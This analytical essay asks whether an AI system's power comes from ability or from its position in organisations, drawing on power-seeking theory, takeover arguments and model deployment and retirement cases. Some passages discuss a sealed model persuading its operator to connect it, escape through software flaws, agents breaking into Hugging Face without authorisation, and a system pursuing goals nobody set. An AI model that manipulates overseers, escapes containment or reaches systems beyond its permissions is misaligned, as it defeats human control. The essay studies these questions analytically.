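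Patel argues that training AI systems to be good at tasks such as coding does not bring them much closer to power, which depends more on having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. He does not deny that AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have whatever skills Trump has. But he expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the normal way, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

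One reader replied by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Comparisons among powerful people make ability look unimportant because those people have similar amounts of it. Suppose power is ability multiplied by position. If ability varies by a factor of two among politicians while position varies by a factor of a million between a private citizen and a president, position will account for nearly all the differences in power. If an AI system had 1,000 times a person's ability, ability could account for much more of the difference. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure ability on such a scale, but they illustrate why we can't settle what would happen with AI from examples like Trump and Trevithick.

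Other readers argued that a single AI system is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share its memories. One commenter on an Effective Altruism Forum repost of Patel's essay argued that this might matter because people have different abilities. A human group has to bring those abilities together, and power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. Thousands of copies of one model could each have a physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people, and could cooperate without needing a leader whom everyone trusts.

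This is a good reply to Patel's point about cooperation, although it assumes that the copies would want the same thing. It doesn't fully remove the need for position, because the copies have to run on computers that somebody owns, using electricity that someone pays for. Getting more computers takes money, permission or a break-in.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that the debate should be about power rather than intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. By this definition, better tools and knowledge have made people far more powerful than they were 10,000 years ago, although their brains are much the same. Although they define power as an ability, Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside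 the system, so it could not overcome them just by improving its own design. They compare these limits with those on air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI system that beat professional canvassers at raising donations does not refute this prediction, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice. But its success suggests that ability may matter more in persuasion than they expected.

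### An emperor, a founder and a farmer

In *Three Notions of “Power”*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth separates three things that people call power. He illustrates *dominance* with Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys made a show of submission to him, but he often sent them home with gifts worth more than the ones they had brought. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had *bargaining power* after Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012, but he had few people to command because the company had only 13 employees.

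Wentworth's third notion is *getting what you want*. In 1774 the English farmer Benjamin Jesty infected his wife and children with cowpox to protect them from smallpox. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that year, despite his authority and wealth. The king could not easily have bought protection, because hardly anyone knew how to provide it and most people could not tell a real method from a fake.

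Jesty is Wentworth's best example for the ability view because his knowledge did what a king's position could not. But his position also helped him. A clerk in London with the same idea would have had no infected cow nearby, and a servant could not have tried it on his master's children.

Wentworth expects very capable AI systems to rely little on dominance. He argues that hierarchies scale poorly because everything must pass through a few people at the top, whereas market prices give each participant the information and incentives they need. One commenter expected the opposite, arguing that law, defence and taxes all rest on dominance. The commenter added that as intelligence becomes very cheap, a lack of good ideas will hold people back less. Emerson's account of dependence supports this second point. If every farmer could ask an AI system about smallpox, knowing about cowpox would give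 nobody an advantage, and the farmers who owned an infected cow would be in a stronger position.

### Can an able system acquire a position?

People who stress ability can accept that power requires a position and still argue that a capable enough system would get one. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that such a system would not have to seize that position, because companies connect the best AI they can find to anything that makes money or saves lives. A system able to threaten humanity would almost by definition be the best available, so it would probably already be running much of the economy.

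The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading systems. One checks every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its system blindly, makes far more trades and earns far more money. Once organisations have handed over control like this, they find it hard to take back. If an AI has raised the number of lives a hospital saves each week from 100 to 200, removing it looks like killing 100 patients a week. The essay also gives the example of Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the American government considered cutting off all electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, so the country settled for a voluntary dimming of the lights.

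In its essay, MIRI says that AI is making it easier to switch from one system to another, but also that AI will become too hard to remove. These claims are in tension, but both could be true if companies can easily replace any one model but cannot manage without AI altogether. In that case no single model has much leverage, because companies could leave it, as they could leave model M for model N. MIRI accepts that one model may never pull far ahead of the rest, but notes that every major AI company is trying to build one that does. Organisations also keep bad systems, as the British benefits department did, so the most capable system does not always get the position.

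A system might also gain a position through its own efforts, for example if the strong model on the sealed machine persuades its operator to connect it. Suppose the operator reads one message from the model each week, and his chance of giving in is the same every time. If that chance is *p*, the probability that he connects the model within a year is

1 − (1 − p)⁵²

With invented values of 0.1% a week for a weak model and 5% for a strong one, the probability is about 5% for the weak model and 93% for the strong one. If two operators have to give in during the same week, and each decides independently, the strong model's probability falls to about 12%. If nobody reads the messages, the probability is zero for both.

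A system's ability can therefore greatly affect the position it ends up with. But the fact that the model may gain a powerful position later does not show that it has power over the hospitals' suppliers today.

By Weber's definition, even a small chance of getting one's way counts as power, so the model has a little power over its operator today. It has that power only because the operator reads its messages, and being read is a minimal kind of position. A model that escaped through a flaw in the machine's software would not need a reader, but it would need the flaw and something outside the machine that it could reach.

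A system may also gain a position through its own ability but then draw its power from the position. Suppose the strong model persuades the operator and takes over the payments office, and the hospitals later replace it with a weak model to save money. The weak model could never have persuaded the operator, but suppliers now have to meet its requirements to get paid.

### Measuring power by options

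Computer scientists have tried to define power precisely enough to calculate it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They use a *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent's actions move it from one state to another, perhaps with some chance involved. A reward function says how much each state is worth, and different reward functions stand for different goals. Their measure, POWER, is the average of how well a perfect agent could do from a given state across many reward functions:

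POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from state *s*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much less a reward counts with each step of delay. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and E is the average over reward functions.

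Suppose an agent moves straight to an end state and stays there. The reward for each end state is a separate random draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A perfect agent picks the best state it can reach. If it can reach *n* states, the probability that all their rewards are below *x* is xⁿ, so the expected value of the best one is n / (n + 1). That gives 0.50 for one end state, 0.67 for two and 0.75 for three. An agent that chooses at random can expect 0.50 however many states it can reach.

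| | One reachable end state | Three reachable end states |
|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Perfect chooser | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Ability adds nothing for an agent with only one option, and more options add nothing for an agent that cannot tell them apart. The extra 0.25 appears only when an agent has both. If an agent picks the best state with probability *q* and otherwise chooses at random, its expected gain over 0.50 is

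q × (n − 1) / (2(n + 1))

This is a product of ability and position. The agent's skill is *q*, and the rest depends only on how many states the agent can reach. The two are multiplied because of how the example is set up, so this is not evidence that real systems work this way. More options can hurt an agent that chooses badly enough. For example, an agent that always picked the worst of three states could expect only 0.25.

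POWER assumes a perfect agent, so it gives a weak model and a strong one the same score in the same state. Although Turner and colleagues define power as an ability, their measure ranks positions. (An appendix to the paper relaxes the assumption of perfect choice.)

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses a formal definition of power to prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it best to keep options open. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. An agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run would avoid dying under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score. This gives capable systems a possible reason to seek better positions. But the proofs cover only agents that act optimally in environments with finitely many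 states. "Most" also refers to most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, and designers choose rewards for a purpose, so the result may not hold for the rewards they choose. For example, dying would be best if they rewarded only the "game over" state.

*Empowerment* is another measure, based on information theory. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its own future observations:

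empowerment(s) = max I(A; O)

I(A; O) measures how much someone could learn about the agent's actions, A, from its later observations, O. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. If each action reliably leads to a different observation, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, so one reachable end state gives 0 bits and three give about 1.58 bits. If the result is random regardless of the action, empowerment is zero.

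Empowerment also does not measure how well an agent chooses. A model that can approve or reject each of ten invoices, and later sees the results, has 10 bits of empowerment regardless of how well it reads invoices or how much they are worth. Empowerment depends heavily on what counts as an observation. A model that can write 1,000 letters to a file and read them back has about 4,700 bits, even if nobody else ever opens the file. Turner and colleagues say that POWER gives more intuitive results than empowerment in some situations.

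Both measures can also apply to the people around an AI system. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents became adversaries when they minimised a human player's empowerment and became helpful when they maximised it. Stavrianos's *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends POWER to several agents, so one agent's score depends on what the others do. In the example with three end states, suppose a supervisor rules out one of them before the agent chooses. A perfect agent can expect a reward of 0.67 if she picks the state at random, but only 0.50 if she always rules out the agent's favourite, the same as if it had only one option.

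In *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues look for measures of an agent's relative power within an organisation. They represent the work as a *Petri net*, a diagram that can show which steps must finish before others can start. Such a diagram could reveal that every payment needs one model's approval, which you couldn't learn from the model's test scores or the number of messages it sends.

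### An unfinished extension of Dahl's measure

In a short post on the forum LessWrong, Gatlen Culp describes an attempt to extend Dahl's measure to settings with several agents. The extension lets an actor choose among many actions, not just whether to act, and it covers changes in the environment as well as other people's responses. It also includes ways to compare actors, set them against each other and measure a coalition's power. Culp calls the work exploratory and partly abandoned and warns that some proofs may be wrong, so the post is mainly useful for its list of the problems that came up.

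One problem is that a single number loses information about chains of influence. Suppose an AI system affects a family's choice of nursing home only through a nurse. If the system has a power of 0.5 over the nurse's advice and the advice has a power of 0.4 over the family, the system's power over the family is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The result would also be 0.2 if the system had a power of 0.2 over the nurse's advice and the family always followed it. A hospital that wanted to protect families would need to know which case it was in, because getting families to question the nurse would help much only in the second.

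Culp also found no principled way to compare power over different kinds of outcome, which Dahl had already thought impossible in general. The analyst still has to decide who the actor is and what it could have done. The actor could be the payments model, the model together with its instructions, or the hospitals that run it. If the analyst counts only approving and rejecting as actions, the results will omit the model's power to persuade a clerk in writing. Culp concluded that power has to be modelled as relational rather than absolute, and that a complete analysis would also need an account of what each party wants.

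## Do ability and embeddedness come apart in deployed AI systems?

If power came mainly from ability, people would rely most on the most capable model and leave it when a better one appeared. Deployed systems offer a rough check on this. Researchers constantly test what models can do, and firms are surveyed about whether they use AI. Embeddedness is harder to observe, so much of the evidence about it comes from what happens when a company withdraws a model.

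### Two numbers that both went up

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score rose from about 154 in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, to about 162 in June 2026. Over nearly the same period, from November 2025 to July 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in the Census Bureau's survey.

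We can't compare the growth of ability and adoption in percentages, because the zero on Epoch's ability index is arbitrary. The index rose 8 points from 154, or 5%, and adoption rose four percentage points from 18%, or 22%, so adoption seems to have grown four times as fast. But if Epoch subtracted 130 from every score, the same 8-point rise would take the index from 24 to 32, an increase of a third, and ability would seem to have grown faster.

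A point on the index has no fixed practical meaning either. Epoch AI calls a value on its own "an abstract number" and uses S-shaped logistic curves to translate it into expected scores on particular tests. The simplest curve of this kind is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

where C is the model's index value, d is the value at which a model would score 50%, and a sets how steeply scores rise around that point. Suppose a is 0.2. On a test with d = 160, going from 154 to 162 raises the expected score from 23% to 60%. On a much harder test with d = 190, the expected score stays below 1%. An insurer whose claims resemble the first test would notice a large improvement, while one whose claims resemble the second would notice nothing.

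The share of firms using AI has a true zero and a ceiling of 100%, but it measures how widely firms use AI, not how much they rely on it. A bakery that asks a chatbot for a slogan once a week, and could stop tomorrow, counts the same as a hospital that cannot pay its suppliers without an AI system's approval.

Each series can still be compared with its own past. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the score would rise about eight points in seven months, so the rise up to June 2026 was ordinary. The pace then picked up, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, a rise of 20 points in a year. A little of that rise may come from Epoch's move to a new statistical model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says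 gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

A rise in both model ability and the number of users doesn't show whether one caused the other. Better models probably attracted some of the new users, but lower prices or a competitor's example could also have attracted some. Comparing models that were available at the same time is more informative.

### Are the most used models the most able?

AI systems often have abilities that are not embedded in how people work. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, distinguishes the development of an ability from its deployment in a product and from its diffusion, which requires people to change how they work. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after these models came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used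 them on any given day.

GPT-5 introduced automatic switching between models, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. Many users could already have picked a thinking model from a menu, so the new default must explain much of the increase. But GPT-5 was also a new model, so the increase doesn't isolate the effect of a model's position.

Doctors were also slow to use AI for diagnosis, at least in the early years. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. Most used AI for something, but that included transcribing dictated notes. A survey that asked only whether doctors used AI would have counted transcription together with uses that could change a diagnosis.

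Models of similar ability can also differ greatly in how much they are used. In August 2026, the head of the coding tool Cursor said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol an index score of 162, only two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A general score can hide differences that matter to programmers. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra, for example, came first overall but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering. Price and habit may also have kept OpenAI's share low. Even so, no one could have predicted the 5% share from the index.

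Greater ability can lead to narrower use when a company keeps its most capable model from most customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers.

PYMNTS also describes Meta's Muse Ember, a cheap model built for repetitive tasks while a bigger model does the planning. Suppose the bigger model writes one plan and Muse Ember carries out its 500 steps. Muse Ember would account for nearly all the traffic, but the bigger model would have chosen the steps. Ranking the two by use would be misleading about which had more influence on the result, much as message counts were in the experiments with networks of agents.

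The most capable model also changes often. When Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another index, run by Artificial Analysis, PYMNTS reported that the lead had changed hands again. A company that always wanted the best model would have to keep testing and switching. Many evidently don't, because OpenAI was still selling access to the original GPT-5 in November 2026, when the record on Epoch's index was 24 points above GPT-5's score.

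### When a company takes a model away

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025 and brought GPT-4o back the same month after users protested. These users had grown used to the older model, and some felt emotionally attached to it. They could switch immediately to GPT-5, which scored better on tests and was available in the same chat window, or easily move to a rival chatbot. OpenAI made both decisions, although the users' reaction prompted the second.

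Users may have protested because GPT-4o had an ability the tests didn't measure, such as being better at friendly conversation. Or they may have built habits around it and would have objected to losing any model they had used for a year. One way to find out would be to have people who had used neither model try both without knowing which was which. If they also preferred GPT-4o, that would suggest ability, whereas a preference only among its existing users would suggest embeddedness.

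OpenAI later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the protest didn't give users lasting control. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' programs send requests to a model. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 14 January 2027 as the date the remaining versions leave the API, and GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, as the replacement. According to the same source, the only way to avoid such retirements is to run an open model on your own server. The bank in Madrid that downloaded its model avoids them this way.

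The retirement of GPT-5 from the API affects businesses more than private users. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that OpenAI announced the date on 11 June, giving customers the usual six months. After the shutdown, requests for GPT-5 return an error. Versions that customers have fine-tuned on their own data stop working the same day. OpenAI made these decisions alone, and customers can move to its newer models or to another supplier.

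This case is useful because the recommended replacements are more capable. Unlike the accounting firm's alternative, the new model may well be worth more than the old one, in which case any loss must come from switching itself or from a higher price.

Switching models is easy for most programs. TecAdmin says that changing the model's name in the code is usually enough, although the new models reject some settings that the old ones accepted. Switching would be much harder for a firm that had trained its own version of GPT-5 on ten years of contracts.

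Customers who have to leave GPT-5 mini may pay more or less, depending on which model they move to. GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The recommended replacement, GPT-6.1 Terra, costs $1.00 and $5.00. A firm that sends a billion tokens a month and gets 100 million back would see its bill rise from $450 to $1,500. If the simpler GPT-6 Luna is good enough, at $0.10 and $0.50, the bill would fall to $150. OpenAI can make every customer move by a certain date, but it has much less power to make them pay more, because some may be able to use the cheaper model.

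Google handles some retirements differently. From 1 December 2026, it sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models. Customers' programs keep running, but the answers, speed and cost can change. An auditor who looked only for interruptions would find none, even though Google had replaced the model in many programs without asking their users.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor's dispute with OpenAI began after SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI said that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor, with a proposed cutoff on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explained that it was not confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. According to OpenAI, Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought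 Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had broken OpenAI's terms.

OpenAI could act because the contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed hands. No model had become better or worse. But ability did play a part in the decision. OpenAI said that more capable models gave it more responsibility for how customers used them, and mentioned its forthcoming model Astra in particular. Cursor was to get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

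OpenAI said that developers who used its models in Cursor would be most affected. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that they could still connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor or reach the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) adds that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. But Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026) points out that some of Cursor's most convenient features work only when Cursor supplies the model, so a developer with a personal account would lose them.

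During the dispute, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put its use of OpenAI models at 5%, which suggests that Cursor as a whole did not depend heavily on OpenAI. But he had good reason to reassure customers, and reports differ on what the figure measures. International Business Times quotes him as saying 5% of user traffic, whereas Engadget reports 5% of customers. If half of all customers used an OpenAI model for one task in ten, those models would handle about 5% of the traffic, but half the customers would notice if they disappeared.

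OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended the access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. By then SpaceX had changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the product will offer OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including Astra, and that the deal has stronger protections covering how people use the models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

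OpenAI may have changed its mind because it also needed Cursor. Clubic relays guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, that SpaceX wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had just paid $60 billion for, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. Nobody has confirmed these motives. If the guesses are right, each company depended on the other, and Emerson's theory would predict that a compromise was more likely than a complete break. More simply, the stronger protections may have given OpenAI what it had wanted all along.

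OpenAI made the threat, and both companies had to agree to the settlement. The developers had no vote on either. Because their access continued, nobody learned how many of them would have changed models, connected their own accounts or left Cursor. The dispute is therefore better evidence of who could interrupt the service than of how much an interruption would have hurt.

In all these cases, somebody granted a position and could withdraw it, but ability can also produce effects without such a position. In 2026, several laboratories' agents reached outside systems that nobody had authorised them to use. In the best-known case, which Engadget mentions, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI contained the agents, which ended their access, and then slowed the development of Astra.

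### How could embeddedness be measured?

A measure of embeddedness has to cover both how much work goes through a system and what would happen to that work without it. Suppose a council uses one AI system to summarise incoming letters and another to approve emergency housing payments. To compare how embedded the two are, the council would need to know how many letters and payments they handle and what would happen to that work if each system were removed.

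| | Letter summaries | Payment approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the council's decisions that use the system | 90% | 10% |
| Share of those decisions that would stop without it | 2% | 95% |
| Share of all decisions that would stop | 1.8% | 9.5% |
| Time until the work is back to normal | 1 day | 3 weeks |
| Cost of switching to another system | £5,000 | £200,000 |

The letter system handles nine times as many decisions as the payments system, but switching off the payments system would stop about five times as many decisions as switching off the letter system. Staff can read letters themselves if they have to, but they can't approve payments if the council has moved the records into the AI system and retired the old software. The letter system might well run on the more capable model.

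Switching cost is the easiest of these measures to express in pounds. The council could estimate it by moving one real task to another supplier and recording the hours, errors and bills. Managers may never have tried to switch, so their estimates would be a poor substitute. Popular AI lists things that can tie a programmer to one supplier, including prompts, tests, stored memory and the routines that agents follow. The council could go through a similar list and check which items still worked after the move.

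In the share of decisions, a payment that keeps a family housed counts the same as a letter about a parking permit, so the council might report urgent decisions separately. It would also have to decide whether a decision "uses" the system if a clerk glances at the summary and then reads the whole letter. Dahl's measure would help with this, but it doesn't capture embeddedness, because staff might follow a system's advice every time and still manage well when it failed.

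To measure the time to restore service, the council could switch off each system for a day without warning staff, and record how long the work takes to recover by other means. A manager would be ready to turn the system back on in an emergency. The time engineers need to restart the system measures only how quickly they can repair it.

Recovery time also doesn't show how severe the disruption is. Suppose one office loses 60% of its work on the first day, 30% on the second and 10% on the third, for a total of one day's work. Another office loses 10% every day for 20 days, for a total of two days' work. The second office took far longer to recover, but the first came closer to shutting down.

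How much notice users get affects all of these results. ChatGPT's users lost GPT-4o suddenly in August 2025, Cursor's developers had eleven weeks, and GPT-5's API customers had six months. The same system may look barely embedded if its users have half a year to replace it and deeply embedded if it fails overnight. Comparing two systems would therefore require giving both sets of users the same notice.

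### The AI Power Disparity Index

The most ambitious proposal for measuring power in this area is the AI Power Disparity Index (2025). It would measure the power that people and organisations have over one another. It would not score AI systems themselves, because it treats a capable model as one of the resources a technology company can use, alongside money, data and expertise.

The proposal starts with four groups: academia, civil society, governments and the technology sector. For each pair of groups, A and B, it takes Dahl's four items, renames the amount the "degree" and adds Harsanyi's two costs. The result is a list of six entries:

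(bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

For governments' power over technology companies, for example, the means would include the ability to pass laws, and the scope would include the companies' conduct. The proposal warns that the entries may not be comparable, so it calls for publishing a profile of each relationship and a written report alongside any overall figure.

The index has no scores yet. To choose the indicators, its designers recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity should make it easier for a small charity to disagree with a large company. But experts may still rate an organisation by its reputation for power, and US Steel in Gary shows that a reputation can have effects of its own. Records of what happened when somebody refused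 a demand would help check the experts' answers.

The Cursor dispute would be hard to see in the index as it stands, because OpenAI and SpaceX both belong to the technology sector. The proposal allows for splitting that sector into individual companies, and a deliberate threat to cancel a contract would then fit the framework well. The index would be less suited to structural power, since it focuses on power that one actor exercises over another. If a ministry gradually became unable to work without one supplier's model, and the supplier never asked for anything, the index might record little.

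It could help to limit the last of the six entries, the cost to B, to what B would lose by refusing A. The proposal describes it both that way and as what B would lose by complying, but only the loss from refusing measures dependence. For SpaceX, complying meant accepting stronger protections, while refusing would have meant losing OpenAI's models. For the ministry, a switch-off test could estimate the loss from refusing before the supplier had made any demand.

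## Can an AI system hold power, or only the people and firms behind it?

In the 2025 preface to his book *Power*, Lukes gives reasons for not counting AI systems as holders of power, and the AI Power Disparity Index does not count them either. In its thinnest sense, he writes, power is the capacity of any source to produce effects, as in horse power or electric power. In social and political life, though, he attributes power only to agents, whether individuals or groups, and not to impersonal structures or "machines or algorithms".

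Lukes makes almost no predictions about AI because he thinks nobody can be confident about its effects while they are still unfolding. He says only that it obviously empowers people who have the expertise to use it over people who don't. His exclusion of machines from the holders of power is therefore a claim about what power is, and it depends on the reasons he gives.

### Would the reasons survive a system with its own goals?

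Lukes says people hold the powerful responsible and assume that power advances the interests of whoever has it. He adds that AI models lack independent judgment, by which he means the ability to stand back and tell what is moral from what is merely customary.

Suppose a freight company asks its AI system only for the cheapest routes, but the system starts sending ships to whichever ports give it the most data, pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

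The argument from interests would fail first. Lukes himself allows that power may serve the "desires and purposes" of the powerful instead of their interests, and this system would have a purpose. Whether anything can be good or bad for the system is a separate question.

The reason based on responsibility would only partly fail. Punishing the system might be pointless, and a court would still seek to hold the company responsible. But as Morriss observed, people also use the concept of power to plan around one another. A port manager who wanted more ships would have to work out the system's goals, and for that purpose the system would count as powerful even if no court could punish it.

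Lukes's point about independent judgment would still stand, because a system can pursue a goal relentlessly without distinguishing morality from custom. But independent judgment is a poor test of power, since a dictator who has never thought about that distinction can still command an army. Lukes's point bears on whether a system could deserve blame, which is a separate question from whether people have to adapt to its goals.

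Lukes's restriction of power to agents also fits awkwardly with two of his own examples, exploitation and nudging. He counts both as forms of power that some people have over others. Yet he says that exploitation can work through impersonal compulsion, and that a nudge may be so built into the available options that nobody can trace it to a particular agent's manipulation. He could reply that somebody still benefits from these arrangements, but that would mean that benefiting from an arrangement can be enough for power, even without controlling it.

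### A technology like a market

Lukes relies on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that current models are not agents. The paper groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses what thousands of producers know into one number, which a buyer can use without knowing how the goods are made. A large model similarly compresses a huge body of human text and lets people rework it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

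Farrell and colleagues argue that intelligent agents perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and form new goals. In their view, large models "simply sample and generate text and images" and have no conception of truth. They don't expect more data and computing power to change this, although they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not become an agent.

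They wrote in March 2025, and their description fits the AI agents of 2026 less well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted on computers that responded to them. But a break-in does not show that an agent has goals of its own, because an agent may break a rule while pursuing a goal that somebody set. Lukes's conclusion could therefore still be right even if this account of what models do is out of date.

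In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi define a social technology as a systematic means of reorganising relationships among people. Such technologies rely on *coarse-grainings*, simplified representations that keep some information and discard the rest. The choice of what to discard can help one group at another's expense.

Their example comes from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers and could mix grain of different quality. Suppose, using invented prices, that the top grade requires a quality of 70 out of 100 and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while the grade below sells for $0.80. An owner buys one bushel of quality 80 and another of quality 60 for $1.80 in total, mixes them to an average of 70, and sells both as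 top grade for $2.00. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a system that seemed technical.

The grain grades had large effects, but it was the elevator owners who profited from them. If a model sorts job applicants into "strong" and "weak", an investigator could ask who profits from where the line falls without assuming the model has any power. The comparison is weaker if the model can move the line itself in response to what people do.

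Farrell and Shalizi expect people to keep competing through AI as they did through older systems. In China, lower-level officials have manipulated the statistics their superiors use to judge them. If the superiors turn to reports written by a language model, the officials can try to slant the documents the model uses. Which side gains will depend on details of the technology and on how people respond.

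### Power as other people's compliance

Lukes, Farrell and their colleagues all look for the people behind a machine, whereas actor-network theory, associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour, studies people and things together. *The power of associations* (Latour 1986) contrasts a sociology in which somebody exerts power within a given social structure with one that starts from associations. On this second approach, power is the result of other people's compliance and so cannot explain it. Power also depends on things. For example, a bank's order to freeze an account works only if staff, software and card terminals all carry it out.

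This changes the question of whether the company or the AI system "has" the power. In a similar dispute, one side says that guns kill people, and the other says that people do and the gun is a neutral tool. An analysis in Latour's style would trace what the person and the gun do together.

*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality*, a June 2026 article in the social theory journal *Thesis Eleven*, applies Latour's ideas to AI. It separates the term "power-seeking" from predictions of catastrophe and argues that non-human actors can seek things as well as allow or encourage them. In the proofs by Turner and colleagues, power-seeking instead means that an agent picks actions that keep its options open. A chatbot that ends every reply with another question might count as power-seeking in a looser sense if the habit brings users back, even though the chatbot plans nothing. But using one word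 for both senses makes it harder to distinguish a habit-forming product from a system that would resist being switched off, and the two call for different precautions.

Another 2026 article, *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?*, starts from the philosopher Michel Foucault's distinction between capacity and power. It argues that excluding non-humans from power relations is itself an exercise of power. This may be true in some cases, since a company might want its regulator to see its AI system as a mere tool. But the same company might prefer a court to hold the system responsible. Including AI systems in power relations and excluding them can each serve somebody's interests, so the argument does not settle whether they belong there.

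Latour's approach has also been criticised for making inequality hard to see. *What has become of critique* argues that treating everything symmetrically is ill-suited to understanding social structures, and that a more realist sociology could better examine the centres of power. The Circling Squares blog post *A concept of power without potentia* (2013) keeps Latour's networks but brings back the word "power" to describe an unequal position within them. A president is powerful because of his place among aides, telephone wires, journalists and guns, and his own body contributes very little. A master can easily give a servant orders, while the servant has to work to get any request met, and this asymmetry is real for as long as the network holds.

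A researcher could measure such a slope for an AI system without deciding whether the system is an agent. Suppose software refuses a woman's housing benefit. She loses the rent money that week, but getting the software's rule changed might take her a year and a lawyer's help. The comparison shows that she is at the bottom of a steep slope, but not whether the software or the housing department is at the top.

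### When is a system more than a tool?

Lazar takes a middle position. He uses the term *automatic authorities* for automated systems used to exercise power over people by substantially determining what they may know and have, and what their options will be. If a system only applies rules that somebody programmed, the people who put it in place have the power. But the system itself may have power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for its designers to control effectively.

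As a rough test, Lazar suggests that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. An AI system could meet these conditions without being conscious or morally responsible.

Lazar regards ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users, but his own condition about control makes this less clear. He also says that when such products refuse requests that break the developer's terms, the developer is using the model to govern users. If ChatGPT won't draw a celebrity's face because OpenAI has forbidden it, OpenAI has the power. The case for saying that the system has power is stronger when it advises someone to leave her job in words that nobody at OpenAI chose or checked. Control therefore has to be judged separately for each kind of decision, and the same product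 may be only a tool for some of them.

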